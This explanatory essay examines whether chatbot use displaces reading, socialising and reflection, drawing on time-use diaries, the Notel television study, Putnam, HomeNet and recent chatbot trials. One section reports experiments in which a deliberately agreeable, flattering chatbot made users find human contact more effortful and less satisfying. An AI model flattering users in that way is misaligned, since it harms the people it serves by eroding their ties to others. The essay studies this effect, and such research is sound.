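# Does time spent with AI chatbots replace reading, human contact and time alone with one's thoughts?

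## What the displacement hypothesis claims and how it can be tested

The displacement hypothesis is the claim that time spent on a new medium reduces time spent on other activities. Researchers first developed it for television, tested it again on the internet and social media, and now apply it to AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer in ordinary language and that people use for work, advice and company. If someone spends half an hour of the evening with a chatbot, that time might otherwise have gone to a web search, a television programme, a novel, a phone call to a sister or staring out of the window. Most of the worry is about contact with other people, reading, and time alone with one's thoughts.

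### The daily budget

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) shows how Americans aged 15 and over spent the 1,440 minutes of an average day in 2025: 588 minutes on sleep and other personal care, 310 on leisure and sport, 199 on work (averaged over everyone, employed or not, and over all seven days), 119 on household tasks and 73 on eating and drinking. The other 151 went to everything else, from shopping and childcare to phone calls. Leisure included 157 minutes of television and 35 of face-to-face socialising. The total is always 24 hours, so any time recorded for a new activity must reduce the time recorded for something else.

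Adding up the hours in a day cannot show which activity chatbot time replaces, and sometimes it replaces nothing that anyone values. People do two things at once, as when someone watching a film asks a chatbot for an actor's name. Chatbots can also shorten a task. If a letter that used to take 40 minutes now takes 15, the chatbot saves 25 minutes. Some chatbot time also comes out of queues and bus rides. In *Where Does the Time Go?*, a study of what social media replaces, Hall, Johnson and Ross describe a principle of "marginal fringe activities", by which a new medium draws mainly on unstructured time and takes a little from many activities rather than a lot from one. Losing unstructured time can still matter, since some people do their thinking on the bus.

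The displacement ratio is the number of minutes of another activity lost for each minute spent with a chatbot. Suppose a woman starts using a chatbot for 30 minutes a day, and as a result her web searching falls by 15 minutes, her television by 12 and her conversation with friends by 3. The ratios are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If each minute holds only one activity, the ratios for all other activities must add up to 1, because each added minute with the chatbot leaves one minute less for everything else.

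Now suppose she spends the 30 minutes using the chatbot to draft a report that used to take her 50. The ratio for unaided writing is 50/30, or 1.67, and she saves 20 minutes. If she spends them with friends, the ratio for time with friends is −0.67, which is negative because chatbot use increased that time. The ratios still sum to 1. With multitasking, the sum can fall below 1. If she keeps watching television while she chats for 20 of the 30 minutes, chatbot use replaces only 10 minutes of other activities, and the ratios sum to a third.

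A small ratio can still matter if the displaced activity takes up little of the day. Losing three minutes from 35 minutes of socialising cuts it by about 9 percent, while losing three minutes of television would cut viewing by 2 percent. There is also no reason to expect the ratio to stay constant, because the first ten minutes of chatbot use may fill a gap in the day, but a third hour has to replace another activity.

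In the social media study, Hall and colleagues followed 69 participants who spent part of the time on social media and part off it. On days without it, participants worked 32 minutes more and browsed the web 6 minutes more. They used social media for 72 minutes a day on average, which implies roughly 0.4 extra minutes of work and 0.1 of browsing for each minute of social media given up. Time with close friends and family did not change detectably.

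### Losing minutes, occasions or appeal

The most familiar way for one activity to displace another is by taking up its time. *Internet Use, Interpersonal Relations, and Sociability* (Nie, Hillygus and Erbring, 2008) describes this as "hydraulic". In its account, time online competes with time face to face, and where and when people go online determines which relationships lose time.

A chatbot can also remove the reason for an activity. Suppose a man with a leaking tap asks a chatbot what to do and gets an answer in two minutes. Without it, he would have phoned his father and talked for twenty minutes, mostly about other things. The displacement ratio here is 10, so a finding that people spend few minutes with chatbots would not rule out a large loss of contact. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct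 form of this, in which the chatbot replaces a person the user would have asked for help, from an incidental form, in which it takes over a task that would have brought the user into contact with others. Brainstorming at work is an example of the incidental form, because it usually involves colleagues even though company isn't its purpose.

Chatbots can also make another activity less appealing, even when people still have the time and occasion for it. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot that was either designed to agree with them or neutral. Those who used the agreeable chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (a difference of 0.18 standard deviations), and felt more strongly that they had already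 talked the matter through enough (0.26). Both effects are small. People who feel they have talked enough also have one less reason to call anyone, so in practice the loss of appeal overlaps with the loss of occasions.

In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of an agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, against 5.70 for users of a neutral one. Time spent with other people did not differ measurably, so counting only minutes would not have revealed the difference in satisfaction. Because the trial compared two styles of chatbot, the result is evidence about flattery more than about chatbots in general.

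### What a chatbot can stand in for

Displacement theory predicts that a new medium will displace its closest functional equivalents first and most. Two activities are functionally equivalent when they serve the same need. The standard example is cinema, which lost much of its audience as television spread. The prediction is harder to apply to chatbots because they serve so many needs. Someone worried about a rash might ask a chatbot instead of using a search engine or asking a pharmacist or their mother, and they lose human contact only if the chatbot replaces the pharmacist or the mother.

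Companion use means using a chatbot for company, friendship, romance or emotional support, while advice use means asking it for information, guidance or help that another person might have given. The same user often does both. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for conversation with invented personas, twice over about a year. Of the 331 who answered both surveys and were still using chatbots, 153 described more than one kind of use in the first survey and 180 in the second.

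Companionship is a small part of how people use general-purpose chatbots. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Aaron Chatterji and others of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. Practical guidance made up 28.8 percent, seeking information 24.4 percent and writing 23.9 percent.

Those figures suggest that little ChatGPT use resembles talking to a friend, but the chatbot could still displace human contact, because people also get practical guidance and information from one another. A count of topics doesn't show whether a question would otherwise have gone to a colleague or a search engine. The figures also measure messages rather than minutes or people. Among the ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited for their own experiment, relationships and personal reflection made up just 3.2 percent of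 conversations, yet only a fifth of participants said they had never used AI for social purposes. And because the figures cover only ChatGPT, they leave out platforms built for companionship.

### Four kinds of evidence

The main obstacle to testing the displacement hypothesis is selection, the possibility that heavy chatbot users already differed from other people before they started using chatbots. Suppose a survey finds that heavy users see their friends less. Chatbots may have taken up time they would have spent with friends, or people with few friends may have turned to chatbots. Time diaries, activity logs, panel studies and randomised trials vary widely in how well they deal with this problem.

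**Time diaries** record everything a person did during one day, in order, with durations. For the American survey, interviewers telephone one randomly chosen member of each sampled household, once, and go through the period from 4 a.m. the day before to 4 a.m. on the day of the call. They ask how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, who else was there. About 6,100 people took part in 2025. The method's main strength is that the activities must add up to 24 hours, so more time on one means less on others. Its main weakness for this subject is that the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only the main activity and collects nothing on secondary activities except childcare, so it misses a question put to a chatbot about an actor during a film. Because each person reports a single day, the diaries also can't show how someone's use of time changed after they took up chatbots. Even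 within that day, the cause can run the other way, as when someone spends the evening with a chatbot because a friend cancelled dinner.

**Activity logs** are automatic records from a browser, a phone or the service itself. They are useful because people estimate their own media use poorly. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons between what people said and what their devices recorded, mostly for phones and social media, and found a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average self-report fell within 5 percent of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons. Overestimates and underestimates were equally common, so researchers cannot correct everyone's answers in one direction. There is little reason to think that people remember chatbot sessions any better. Logs also show the order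 of events, so a researcher can check whether someone's visits to search engines fell after their first visit to a chatbot. But logs don't show why the person started that week, perhaps because of a new job that changed everything else as well. Browser logs also don't record whether someone had a conversation over dinner.

**Panel studies** question the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare each person with their earlier self and account for differences that existed at the start. How well this works depends on what they measured and when. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of twelve months. People who engaged more with chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person, but both measurements came from the follow-up survey, so it is unknown which came first. The study also lost more than 60 percent of its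 sample, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. Even in a panel with perfect timing, an outside event such as a divorce or a move to a new city could change both chatbot use and social life.

**Randomised trials** deal with selection by assigning chatbot use at random. The groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences between them to the chatbot. They can give a chatbot to people who were not using one, to measure its effects on newcomers. Or they can run a deactivation experiment, in which randomly chosen users give up a technology for a period and are compared with others who keep it.

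Zhao and colleagues did the second with 625 ChatGPT users in the United States. They asked one group to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the control group to do so for one day, to keep the control group from dropping out or guessing what answers the researchers hoped for. The researchers used a browser extension to block 36 web addresses and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. About 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the control group failed to finish, and 81 percent of those who finished the two weeks complied fully. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes anyone who would have wanted more.

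Hall and colleagues warn that what people do when they give up a medium is probably not what it displaced when they first adopted it. For example, someone who stopped ringing a friend for advice after adopting ChatGPT may have since lost touch with that friend, and so turn to a search engine during a two-week trial without ChatGPT. The trial would then understate how much contact ChatGPT had displaced. It could also overstate the long-run effect of giving up ChatGPT if people make an effort for two weeks that they would not keep up. And because the people around each participant still have chatbots, a trial on scattered individuals cannot recreate a town or an office without them.

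### Three views of the same half hour

The displacement view is that chatbots take up time people would otherwise spend with others, reading or reflecting, or remove occasions for human contact. The efficiency view is that chatbots mainly replace similar activities, such as web search, and free up time for other activities. The supplement view is that they add company or support where little was available, or help people approach others.

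The first view implies positive displacement ratios for time with friends and books. The second implies a large ratio for searching and unaided writing, and ratios near or below zero for the activities that receive the freed time. The supplement view implies a ratio near zero for human contact among isolated people, who had little of it to lose, and a negative one where a chatbot helps someone contact another person. A single population could easily contain users of all three kinds, so much of the disagreement is about how common each kind is.

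## The view that chatbots take time from people and books

Much of the case for the displacement view is based on older media, especially television and the early internet. Proponents argue that both reduced the time people spent with each other, and that chatbots could replace conversation more easily than either.

### A town before and after television

In 1973 Tannis MacBeth Williams, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, learned that a town in the east of the province had no television reception but would get it later that year. Her team called the town "Notel" to protect its residents' privacy. Notel had 658 residents, a railway, telephones, radio, a newspaper and a cinema, according to McMillen's *The Town Without Television, Part 1*, an illustrated account that one of Williams's former research assistants has called very accurate. The town lay in a deep valley where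 the mountains blocked the signal. Some residents had already bought television sets.

Notel's residents had unused sets and had petitioned for a signal, so they lacked television because of geography rather than taste. This matters because a household that refuses television probably differs from its neighbours in other ways, which is the selection problem again.

Williams's team collected data in 1973 and returned in 1975. According to Joy's 1978 thesis from the project, *Television exposure and children's aggressive behaviour*, Notel had by then received one channel, the CBC, for two years. The team also studied two comparison towns over the same period: Unitel, which already had one channel, and Multitel, which had several. If a weak economy had kept people away from clubs across British Columbia in 1975, attendance would have fallen in all three towns, whereas an effect of television's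 arrival should show up mainly in Notel.

After television came to Notel, people of all ages took part in fewer social, recreational and community activities, according to the political scientist Robert Putnam's summary in *Tuning In, Tuning Out* (1995). In a review of Williams's book *The Impact of Television* (1986) for *Canadian Psychology*, Preston (1987) called the research excellent and expected the book to become a classic. But the study covered one small town and ended only two years after television arrived there.

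The evidence on reading is more mixed. CCT (1996), in a report on television and literacy, cites a study from the Notel project and two from the early 1970s as signs that people spend less time on books, and reading scores fall, after television arrives. But Daniel Anderson and Patricia Collins found that television mostly replaced films, radio, comic books and sport, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Surprising Findings on Kids and TV* (1988). Their large review for the US Department of Education included research on towns with and without television. Any harm to reading achievement seemed to occur in the early years of elementary school and was probably temporary. Collins pointed out that children had not read much before television either, so it had little reading time to replace.

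Williams also tested how well people came up with ideas. Before television, children in Notel were better than children in the other towns at thinking of alternative uses for an object. Two years after it arrived, their scores had dropped to the same level as everyone else's. Adults in Notel had also solved creative problems faster than adults elsewhere before television, and those who failed had kept trying longer. The tests measured performance, so they cannot show whether scores fell because people lost practice in unoccupied thinking, as a holder of the displacement view might argue, or because they lost some other activity.

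### Bowling alone

Putnam used Notel to support a larger claim, that Americans were joining fewer groups and trusting one another less. He calls this a decline in social capital, the networks, norms and trust that help people act together. In a magazine version of the same lecture, he cites time diaries from 1965, 1975 and 1985, in which time spent socialising informally fell by perhaps a quarter and time on clubs and organisations by roughly half.

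He then went through the possible causes. Moving house was not the explanation, because Americans were moving no more often than before. Long working hours did not fit either, because people who worked longer belonged to more groups. They made time for the extra work by watching almost 30 percent less television than other people and spending less time on books, hobbies and doing nothing.

The spread of television matched the timing of the fall in social capital better. About 10 percent of American homes had a set in 1950 and 90 percent had one in 1959, and the generations that grew up afterwards joined fewer associations. After adjusting for education, Putnam found that Americans born in the early 1920s belonged to about 1.9 associations each, compared with 1.1 for those born in the late 1960s. People who read newspapers more than average and watched television less than average belonged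 to 76 percent more organisations than people who did the reverse. Putnam estimated that the growth in viewing might directly account for a quarter to a half of the fall in social capital.

That estimate assumes that viewing caused the difference between heavy and light viewers. Putnam acknowledged that most such studies do not establish the direction of cause, which is why he turned to Notel. His figures also show little sign that television replaced newspapers, since heavy viewers read them about as much as light viewers did.

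The differences between generations are also hard to explain by lost time alone. Television viewing rises with age, particularly after retirement, yet older Americans belonged to more groups than younger ones. If television caused the decline, it probably did so by shaping the habits of people who grew up with it, and such an effect takes decades to appear.

In *Bowling Alone* (2000), the book that grew out of this work, Putnam treated television as one cause among several. The book's publicity, which openresearch.amsterdam reproduces, also lists work, family structure, suburban life and women's changing roles. Putnam had largely ruled out some of these in his 1995 lecture.

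### HomeNet

When the internet arrived, researchers could again study the introduction of a new medium, this time in individual households. In 1995 Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh began a project called HomeNet. According to *In Defense of the Internet*, they recruited 93 families without internet access at home and gave each a computer, a connection and email accounts. They tracked online activity for two years, and asked participants about their social lives and wellbeing at the start and again one to two years later.

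In *Internet Paradox*, Kraut and colleagues (1998) analysed data from 169 people in 73 households. They measured how much participants talked with family members in their household, how many people they kept up with nearby and farther away, and how lonely and depressed they felt. Software recorded how much they used the internet.

Participants who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families. Their social circles shrank, and they became lonelier and more depressed. The changes were small, and the drop in distant contacts was only marginally significant. Kraut and colleagues called the result a paradox because participants used the internet heavily to communicate, and communicating usually does people good.

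HomeNet did not demonstrate that the internet caused harm, although *In Defense of the Internet* singles it out as the one early study that did. Every family received the internet, so Kraut and colleagues could only compare heavier users with lighter ones. Social problems may have led to heavier use instead of resulting from it. For example, a teenager who falls out with her friends has more evenings free to spend online.

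In *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), Kraut and colleagues followed 208 of the participants, more than the 169 in the first analysis, over three years and found that the declines had mostly faded. In 1998 and 1999, they also ran repeated surveys of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or television. In this sample, heavier internet users generally ended up communicating more and had better social involvement and wellbeing. Extraverts and people with plenty of social support did best, while introverts and people with little support did worse, a pattern the researchers called "rich get richer".

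The recovery may have happened because new users were fascinated at first and then returned to their old habits. If so, chatbot users may do the same. Or the internet may have become better for keeping in touch, because by 1998 many more of the participants' friends and relatives were online. The second sample fits this explanation better, because it included many newcomers to the internet, and an initial fascination should have hurt them as well. However, people who choose to buy a computer may differ from families who are given one.

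The second explanation is also the more worrying one for chatbots, because a chatbot doesn't become more useful for reaching friends as more of them start using one, the way email does.

### Evenings, weekends and sociable people

Norman Nie, a political scientist at Stanford, used time diaries to argue against home internet use. Nie and colleagues found that people who spent more time online at home spent much less time with friends and family. Internet use at work was linked to less time with colleagues, but had little connection with time spent with friends and family. Stanford GSB (2002) reports that weekend use was more strongly linked than weekday use to less time for friends, family and social activities.

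These contrasts support Nie's argument. Time online seemed to replace time with whoever was available at that place and hour. If internet users were simply less sociable people, their use at work should also have predicted less time with friends, but it did not.

If functional equivalence holds, the internet should take time from television first. Nie thought it was taking more from family time. Commenting on a later study by his Stanford institute, which ClickZ covered in *Internet Edges Out Family Time More Than TV Time*, he said that internet use had reduced television time less than expected.

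The contrast between home and work doesn't show which came first, though, since people may go online at the weekend because their friends are away. *Web-use and Net-nerds* addressed this by using diaries that a nationally representative British panel kept before and after some of its members started using the web. The apparent harm to sociability disappeared, and new users spent more time on outings such as trips to the cinema and restaurants.

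Nie and two co-authors later used repeated diaries themselves in *Time on the Internet at home, loneliness, and life satisfaction* (2010), a study of American adults in 2004 and 2005. Those who browsed the web more were lonelier and less satisfied with life, and some of the links between internet use and these outcomes persisted when the study followed the same people over time. But the study measured how people felt, so it does little to restore the claim about hours with family.

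*Internet use, social media, and wellbeing* (Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, provides more recent European evidence on wellbeing, using surveys from 30 countries between 2016 and 2024. People who spend more time online may differ from others in ways that also affect their wellbeing, so Ozkok and colleagues used differences in local internet speed to estimate the effect of internet use itself. People with faster connections tend to spend more time online, and the method works if speed affects their wellbeing only through that extra use. This assumption is open to question, because places with fast internet may also have better jobs. With this method, they found that internet use lowered wellbeing, an effect that did not appear in an ordinary regression.

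They also found more negative effects among people who reported being highly socially active, which they consider consistent with the displacement of offline contact. This roughly reverses the 2002 HomeNet pattern, in which sociable people gained most. Displacement would explain the finding simply, since people with full social lives have more contact to lose. But sociable people might also feel worse after seeing photographs of parties they missed, even if they still met others just as often.

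### With nobody at the other end

If the internet's early effects on social life mostly faded, people who hold the displacement view need a reason to expect worse from chatbots. Zhang and colleagues give one in a passage headed "From bowling alone to chatting alone". Telephones, email and social networks connect people with one another, so an hour on the phone may replace a visit but is still spent with someone. An AI companion can take up the same social attention without involving another person.

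Neither television nor a chatbot puts its user in touch with another person, but a chatbot can respond to what the user tells it. A woman who has quarrelled with her sister can ask it for advice, as she might ask a friend. Television couldn't offer that, so it was a closer substitute for films and radio than for conversation. Under the principle of functional equivalence, which holds that a new medium displaces activities that serve the same needs, chatbots compete with conversation more directly than television did.

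A chatbot is also always available and its user doesn't have to give anything in return, while a friend may be asleep, bored with the subject or in need of advice herself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who get used to a chatbot may start to find the give and take of human relationships tiring or unrewarding, and so turn to the chatbot more. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, an agreeable chatbot made people expect to need slightly more effort with someone close to them, which supports one step of this argument.

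The loss can also fall on people who never use a chatbot. Suppose two friends talk for half an hour every Sunday, until one of them starts taking her problems to a chatbot instead. She and her friend each lose 30 minutes of human contact a week. A displacement ratio calculated from her day alone, or an experiment that recruited only her, would miss her friend's loss. Drawing on Putnam, Zhang and colleagues argue that if enough people redirected their attention in this way, the networks, reciprocity and trust that make up social capital could weaken.

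The European data offer weak evidence of such a wider effect. Ozkok and colleagues found that internet use was good for wellbeing when few of a person's peers used social media, and became increasingly harmful as more of them did. This may be because friends who are busy online are harder to meet, but social comparison could produce the same pattern.

For chatbots, all this is so far more an argument than a finding, since the Character.AI panel in the same paper cannot show whether heavy engagement came before or after the lack of company. Constant availability can also mean that a chatbot displaces nothing, because few friends would answer the phone at three in the morning. Friends who are spared repeated conversations about the same breakup may even be happier to meet for dinner.

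Those who worry that chatbots take time from books point more to the chatbots' usefulness than to the company they offer. A student who wants to know why a historian thinks the Ottoman Empire declined can get an answer from a chatbot in a minute, when she might once have read a chapter. Television's effect on reading is a poor guide to how much reading chatbots will replace, because television competed with books mainly as entertainment.

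### What the view has to show

An evening with a chatbot replaces an evening with friends only if the person would otherwise have seen them. The Notel study comes closest to showing that television replaced other activities in this way, because researchers could compare the town with its own past and with two other towns to estimate what would have happened without television. Chatbots reached most places at about the same time, so researchers have little chance of finding a similar town. They have to rely instead on randomised trials, such as the two-week deactivation experiment with ChatGPT users.

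The loss also has to last. HomeNet's declines looked convincing after one to two years but had mostly disappeared after three, so a trial of a few weeks can't show whether a change will last. But if Putnam was right about generations, chatbots would have their largest effects on children who grow up with them, and studies of today's adults would find little. Supporters of the displacement view can fairly raise that possibility, but they can't count it as evidence until researchers have followed those children into adulthood.

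## The view that chatbots mostly replace similar activities and free up time

On the efficiency view, a chatbot mainly replaces web searches and similar tasks, and frees up time. The idea that a new technology mainly replaces similar activities is much older than chatbots and, like the displacement view, draws on the arrival of television.

### What English children gave up

In *Television and the Child*, Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince (1958) compared English children who had a television at home with children who did not. Their main survey was in 1955, when less than half the population watched regularly. They tested 4,500 children aged 10 to 11 and 13 to 14 in four cities, and matched 1,854 of them in pairs by sex, age, intelligence and social class. For a week, before anyone had mentioned television to them, the children kept a diary of everything they did between school and bedtime.

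To check whether viewers already differed from other children before they had television, the team also questioned 2,200 children in Norwich just before a new transmitter opened there. A year later they compared the children whose families had bought a set with matched children whose families had not. In the main survey, viewers went to Sunday school less often than other children. The future viewers in Norwich already went less often before they had a set, which suggests that television did not cause the difference.

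The children who watched television did so for just under two hours a day. They most readily gave up activities that met the same need less well. Radio listening almost stopped. The children who still listened turned to sports commentaries and music rather than plays, which they preferred on television, so radio survived by becoming more specialised. Children also cut back on what Himmelweit and colleagues called "marginal" activities, which they valued little or had never clearly planned. Outdoor play and hobbies mostly held up.

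Whether television replaced an activity depended on the need the activity served, not on how much it resembled television. Younger children went to the cinema less once they could watch at home. Adolescents cut back only slightly, and those who had lived with television for a year went as often as adolescents without it, because they met their friends there.

Children also read fewer books at first, but those who had had television for several years read as many as children without it. Himmelweit and colleagues argued that television could not match the range of subjects in books, so it replaced them only for a while. The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the Norwich evidence because it compares new viewers with long-standing ones, whose families had bought a set earliest, instead of following the same children over time.

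### Activities that did not come back

South Africa was the last industrialised Western country to introduce television. *Television viewing and personality needs of South African adolescents*, by Van Vuuren, de Beer and du Toit, drew on tests of 1,924 pupils who answered questionnaires every year from 1974 to 1978. The first two rounds took place before broadcasts began.

Mutz, Roberts and van Vuuren (1993) used South African panel data to test the displacement hypothesis. As in Notel, the date of television's arrival did not depend on any one family's tastes. Television mainly displaced other media, such as radio and the cinema, as functional equivalence predicts. But when children later watched less, they did not go back to the activities they had dropped.

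The efficiency view does not easily explain this asymmetry. If people gave each hour to its best use, those who cut back on television should have returned to whatever it had replaced. Habits may explain why they did not, and some activities need other people, who may no longer have been available. Age may also be part of the reason, since a boy who gives up comics at 12 is unlikely to want them at 17. For chatbots, the finding supports the warning by Hall and colleagues that people who give up a medium do not necessarily return to what it displaced.

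### Minutes online

The closest precedent for measuring how much time chatbots take from other activities is research on internet use. Wallsten (2013), in *What Are We Not Doing When We're Online*, analysed about 124,000 one-day diaries from the American Time Use Survey for 2003 to 2011. He estimated how time spent on other activities changed with each extra minute of online leisure, adjusting for age, income, education, family, employment and day of the week.

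| Activity | Minutes fewer per minute online | Average minutes a day | Reduction for 100 minutes online, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.27 | 208 | 13% |
| Television and films | 0.12 | 165 | 7% |
| Sleep and other personal care | 0.12 | 565 | 2% |
| Socialising in person | 0.05 | about 40 | about 14% |
| Relaxing and thinking | 0.04 | about 18 | about 20% |

The last column uses 100 minutes because people who spent any leisure time online typically spent about that long. Its figures are right only if the hundredth minute has the same effect as the first, which may not be true.

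Television lost more minutes than any other leisure activity, as the efficiency view would predict. As a share of the time spent on each, however, socialising lost about twice as much as television, and relaxing and thinking lost nearly three times as much. This may be partly because the survey counts online video as television and online games as games, so Wallsten was mostly measuring social networks, portals and search. The figures therefore leave out some of the closest substitutes for television.

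Another problem is that people have more time to browse on days off. This may help explain the large ratio for work, since browsing isn't an obvious substitute for a shift. Hurwitz, Bickham and colleagues (2020), in *Only So Many Hours in a Day*, describe this as the media-as-default hypothesis, in which people use media more on days when they have less else to do. Wallsten adjusted for whether people had a job, but people with jobs also have days off. He described all his results as correlations and noted that people who can't sleep may go online because they are awake.

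The same difficulty affects the dispute over whether internet users were less sociable. Nie argued that home internet use took time from friends and family. The sociologist John Robinson disagreed. In the American diaries and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, he found no consistent link between internet use and less socialising. People who spent more time online reported fewer visits with relatives but more with friends, and internet use was associated with more reading. In the diaries, users and non-users differed mainly in their hours of paid work. Days off and heavier use by teenagers explained only part of that gap.

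Both men could be partly right. If a woman spends Tuesday evening online and sees her friends on Wednesday, a diary for Tuesday would show an evening without them, but her answer to a survey question about how often she sees friends would show no loss. The British panel that followed people before and after they started using the web also found no harm to sociability. Wallsten's ratio of 0.05 falls between the two positions, since it means a loss of only three minutes for each hour online.

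Correlations of this kind can change direction from one place to another. Hurwitz and colleagues collected diaries from the parents of 198 young children in Boston and Mexico City. Children who used screens more played less in Boston but more in Mexico City. In both cities, they spent less time outdoors. A child who stays indoors may have more time for both toys and television, so what a medium appears to displace depends partly on where people spend the day.

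### The closest equivalents of a chatbot

The internet took time from the media most like it. In *Assessing the displacement effects of the Internet*, Lee and Leung (2006) used a random-sample survey and found that the internet displaced television, newspapers and radio. The activities most like using a chatbot are mostly online too.

Web search is the clearest case. Someone who wants to know whether a medicine is safe to take with alcohol can read several pages of search results or ask a chatbot for one answer that takes their other medicines into account. On a forum, they might wait a day for a reply. A how-to video may take eight minutes to show a repair when the viewer needs only one step. Social media is less similar, but a chatbot can fill the same ten idle minutes. In each case the chatbot serves at least one of the same needs, often faster, so Himmelweit's principle predicts that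 people would give up these activities first.

The principle also suggests that some of them will survive in a narrower role, as radio did. People may still use search engines to find a particular shop or an official form, and watch videos to see how a knot is tied.

Browsing records are consistent with this view but don't prove it. Schubert (2026) reports in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home* that American households use ChatGPT alongside Google, LinkedIn, Grammarly and education sites more than alongside entertainment. This shows that people use it for similar tasks. However, people who visit a search engine and a chatbot in the same half hour could be using the two together rather than replacing one with the other.

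The efficiency view is also less reassuring about human contact when chatbots replace forums or social media, because people talk to each other there. A gardener who asks a forum why her tomatoes are splitting gets an answer from another gardener, and perhaps a conversation about varieties. If she asks a chatbot instead, she loses that contact, even though she has only replaced one website with another. The contact may be slight, but it may matter more to someone who rarely goes out.

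### Where the saved minutes go

Economists add that when a tool makes a task faster, people can spend the time they save on whatever they value next. How much they save depends on how often they then do the task. Suppose a man looks up six things a week at ten minutes each, which takes an hour. If a chatbot cuts each lookup to five minutes and he still does six, he saves half an hour. But quicker lookups are also more tempting. At nine a week he saves only 15 minutes, at twelve he saves nothing, and beyond that he spends longer than before.

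Whether chatbots free up time depends on how much more people do when each task takes less time. Chatbots should save more time on tasks with a natural limit, such as filing a tax return, than on looking things up out of curiosity, which has no such limit.

To predict how people will use the time they save, Schubert uses a distinction from earlier work on time use between "leisure luxuries", which take a growing share of people's leisure as they have more of it, and "leisure necessities", which take a shrinking share. He expects households to spend the extra time on more Netflix rather than more online chores, and the browsing records that he and his co-authors studied do show a shift towards leisure sites.

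This supports the efficiency view, but the time saved may not go to friends or books. If someone divided 20 saved minutes the way Americans divide their leisure, about ten would go to television and just over two to seeing people. Someone who prefers television to paperwork would still gain, but the extra social time would do little to make up for any human contact that chatbots replaced elsewhere.

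On the efficiency view, the benefit of a chatbot is only its improvement over what it replaces. Wallsten borrows this point from the economic historian Robert Fogel, who argued that the railways contributed to growth only through their advantage over canals and other existing transport, not through the value of everything they carried. Similarly, when an hour of chatbot use replaces an hour of searching, the hour is neither lost nor gained, and the benefit is how much better the answers are or how much sooner they arrive.

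### When a chatbot serves the same need as a friend

Himmelweit's principle of functional equivalence implies that chatbots leave human contact intact only if they serve a different need. This is doubtful when people use them for advice or company. Talking to a friend may then be the most similar activity, so the principle could count against the efficiency view.

A defender of the view can point to the adolescents who kept going to the cinema even though television offered them films, because the cinema also gave them something that television could not. Friendship also serves many needs. A chatbot can suggest what to say to a difficult manager, but it can't come to a birthday party or ask for help moving house. By this argument, people will stay friends even if they get some of their advice from chatbots instead.

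This works best when people know what they want from an activity. The adolescents wanted to see their friends, so they still had a reason to go out when they no longer needed to for a film. But a man who asks a chatbot about his leaking tap instead of phoning his father may never have thought of those calls as company, so he may not notice the loss soon enough to find another reason to call.

The English study also found that children with television visited other children as often as before and had them round more often, but spent less time in casual company. They also had less time for doing nothing in particular, alone or with others. This fits Himmelweit's principle about marginal time, which predicts that people give up unplanned activities first. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect that people will keep up idle chats or walks spent thinking, and both may matter more to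 them than their lack of planning suggests.

Some children already used television for company in 1958. Himmelweit and colleagues looked separately at the 30 percent who watched most and found they were often shy, insecure and uneasy with other children. For these children, making friends took effort and might not work, while television offered "certain, undemanding companionship". Chatbots are at least as undemanding, and they can also reply. The researchers thought the children's insecurity was more likely to be a cause of heavy viewing than a result, because similar children without television went to the cinema very often instead. That fits the efficiency view, because one source of ready-made company replaced another. But they also thought heavy viewing made matters worse by further reducing the children's outside contacts.

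## The view that chatbots add company where there was little

The shy children in the English study had little company, so television could not replace much of it. The supplement view starts with people like them. A widower who eats alone loses no human contact if he talks to a chatbot over dinner, and the chatbot may only replace a quiz show he was half watching.

Supporters of this view make three claims. The simplest is that chatbots fill hours people would have spent alone. The second is that chatbots comfort people who have nobody to talk to, such as a nurse who gets home from a night shift at six in the morning. The third is that chatbots help people approach others, for example by letting them rehearse an apology. If ten minutes of rehearsal leads to a half-hour phone call, each minute with the chatbot adds three minutes of human contact, which is a displacement ratio of −3.

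To test the claim that chatbots fill empty hours, researchers need to know what people would otherwise have done. The claim that chatbots comfort people is about feelings, so it could be true even of someone who is seeing less and less of other people. Practising a conversation with a chatbot increases human contact only if the person goes on to have that conversation with someone.

### Messages between friends

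In 2007 Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter, communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam, tested the displacement hypothesis against the rival stimulation hypothesis. According to the stimulation hypothesis, online communication leads teenagers to spend more time with the friends they already have, which improves the friendships and makes the teenagers happier.

A survey of 1,210 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 17 found that those who used instant messaging more also spent more time with existing friends and had better friendships, both of which were associated with higher wellbeing. Public chatrooms, where teenagers more often talked to strangers, showed no such benefit. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show which came first, and popular teenagers may have had more people to message. More recent evidence also gives little support to the idea that time online displaces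 time with friends. Hales, in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, followed 653 teenagers over three years and found no link between early social media use and less time with friends.

The Dutch result may not apply to chatbots, because it depended on talking to a friend, who could agree to meet in person. When a girl texts a friend that she is frightened about an exam, the friend gets to know her better and may confide something in return. If she tells a chatbot instead, nobody else learns anything about her. The chatroom result is another reason for doubt, because talking to strangers brought no measurable benefit, even though a stranger can at least become a friend.

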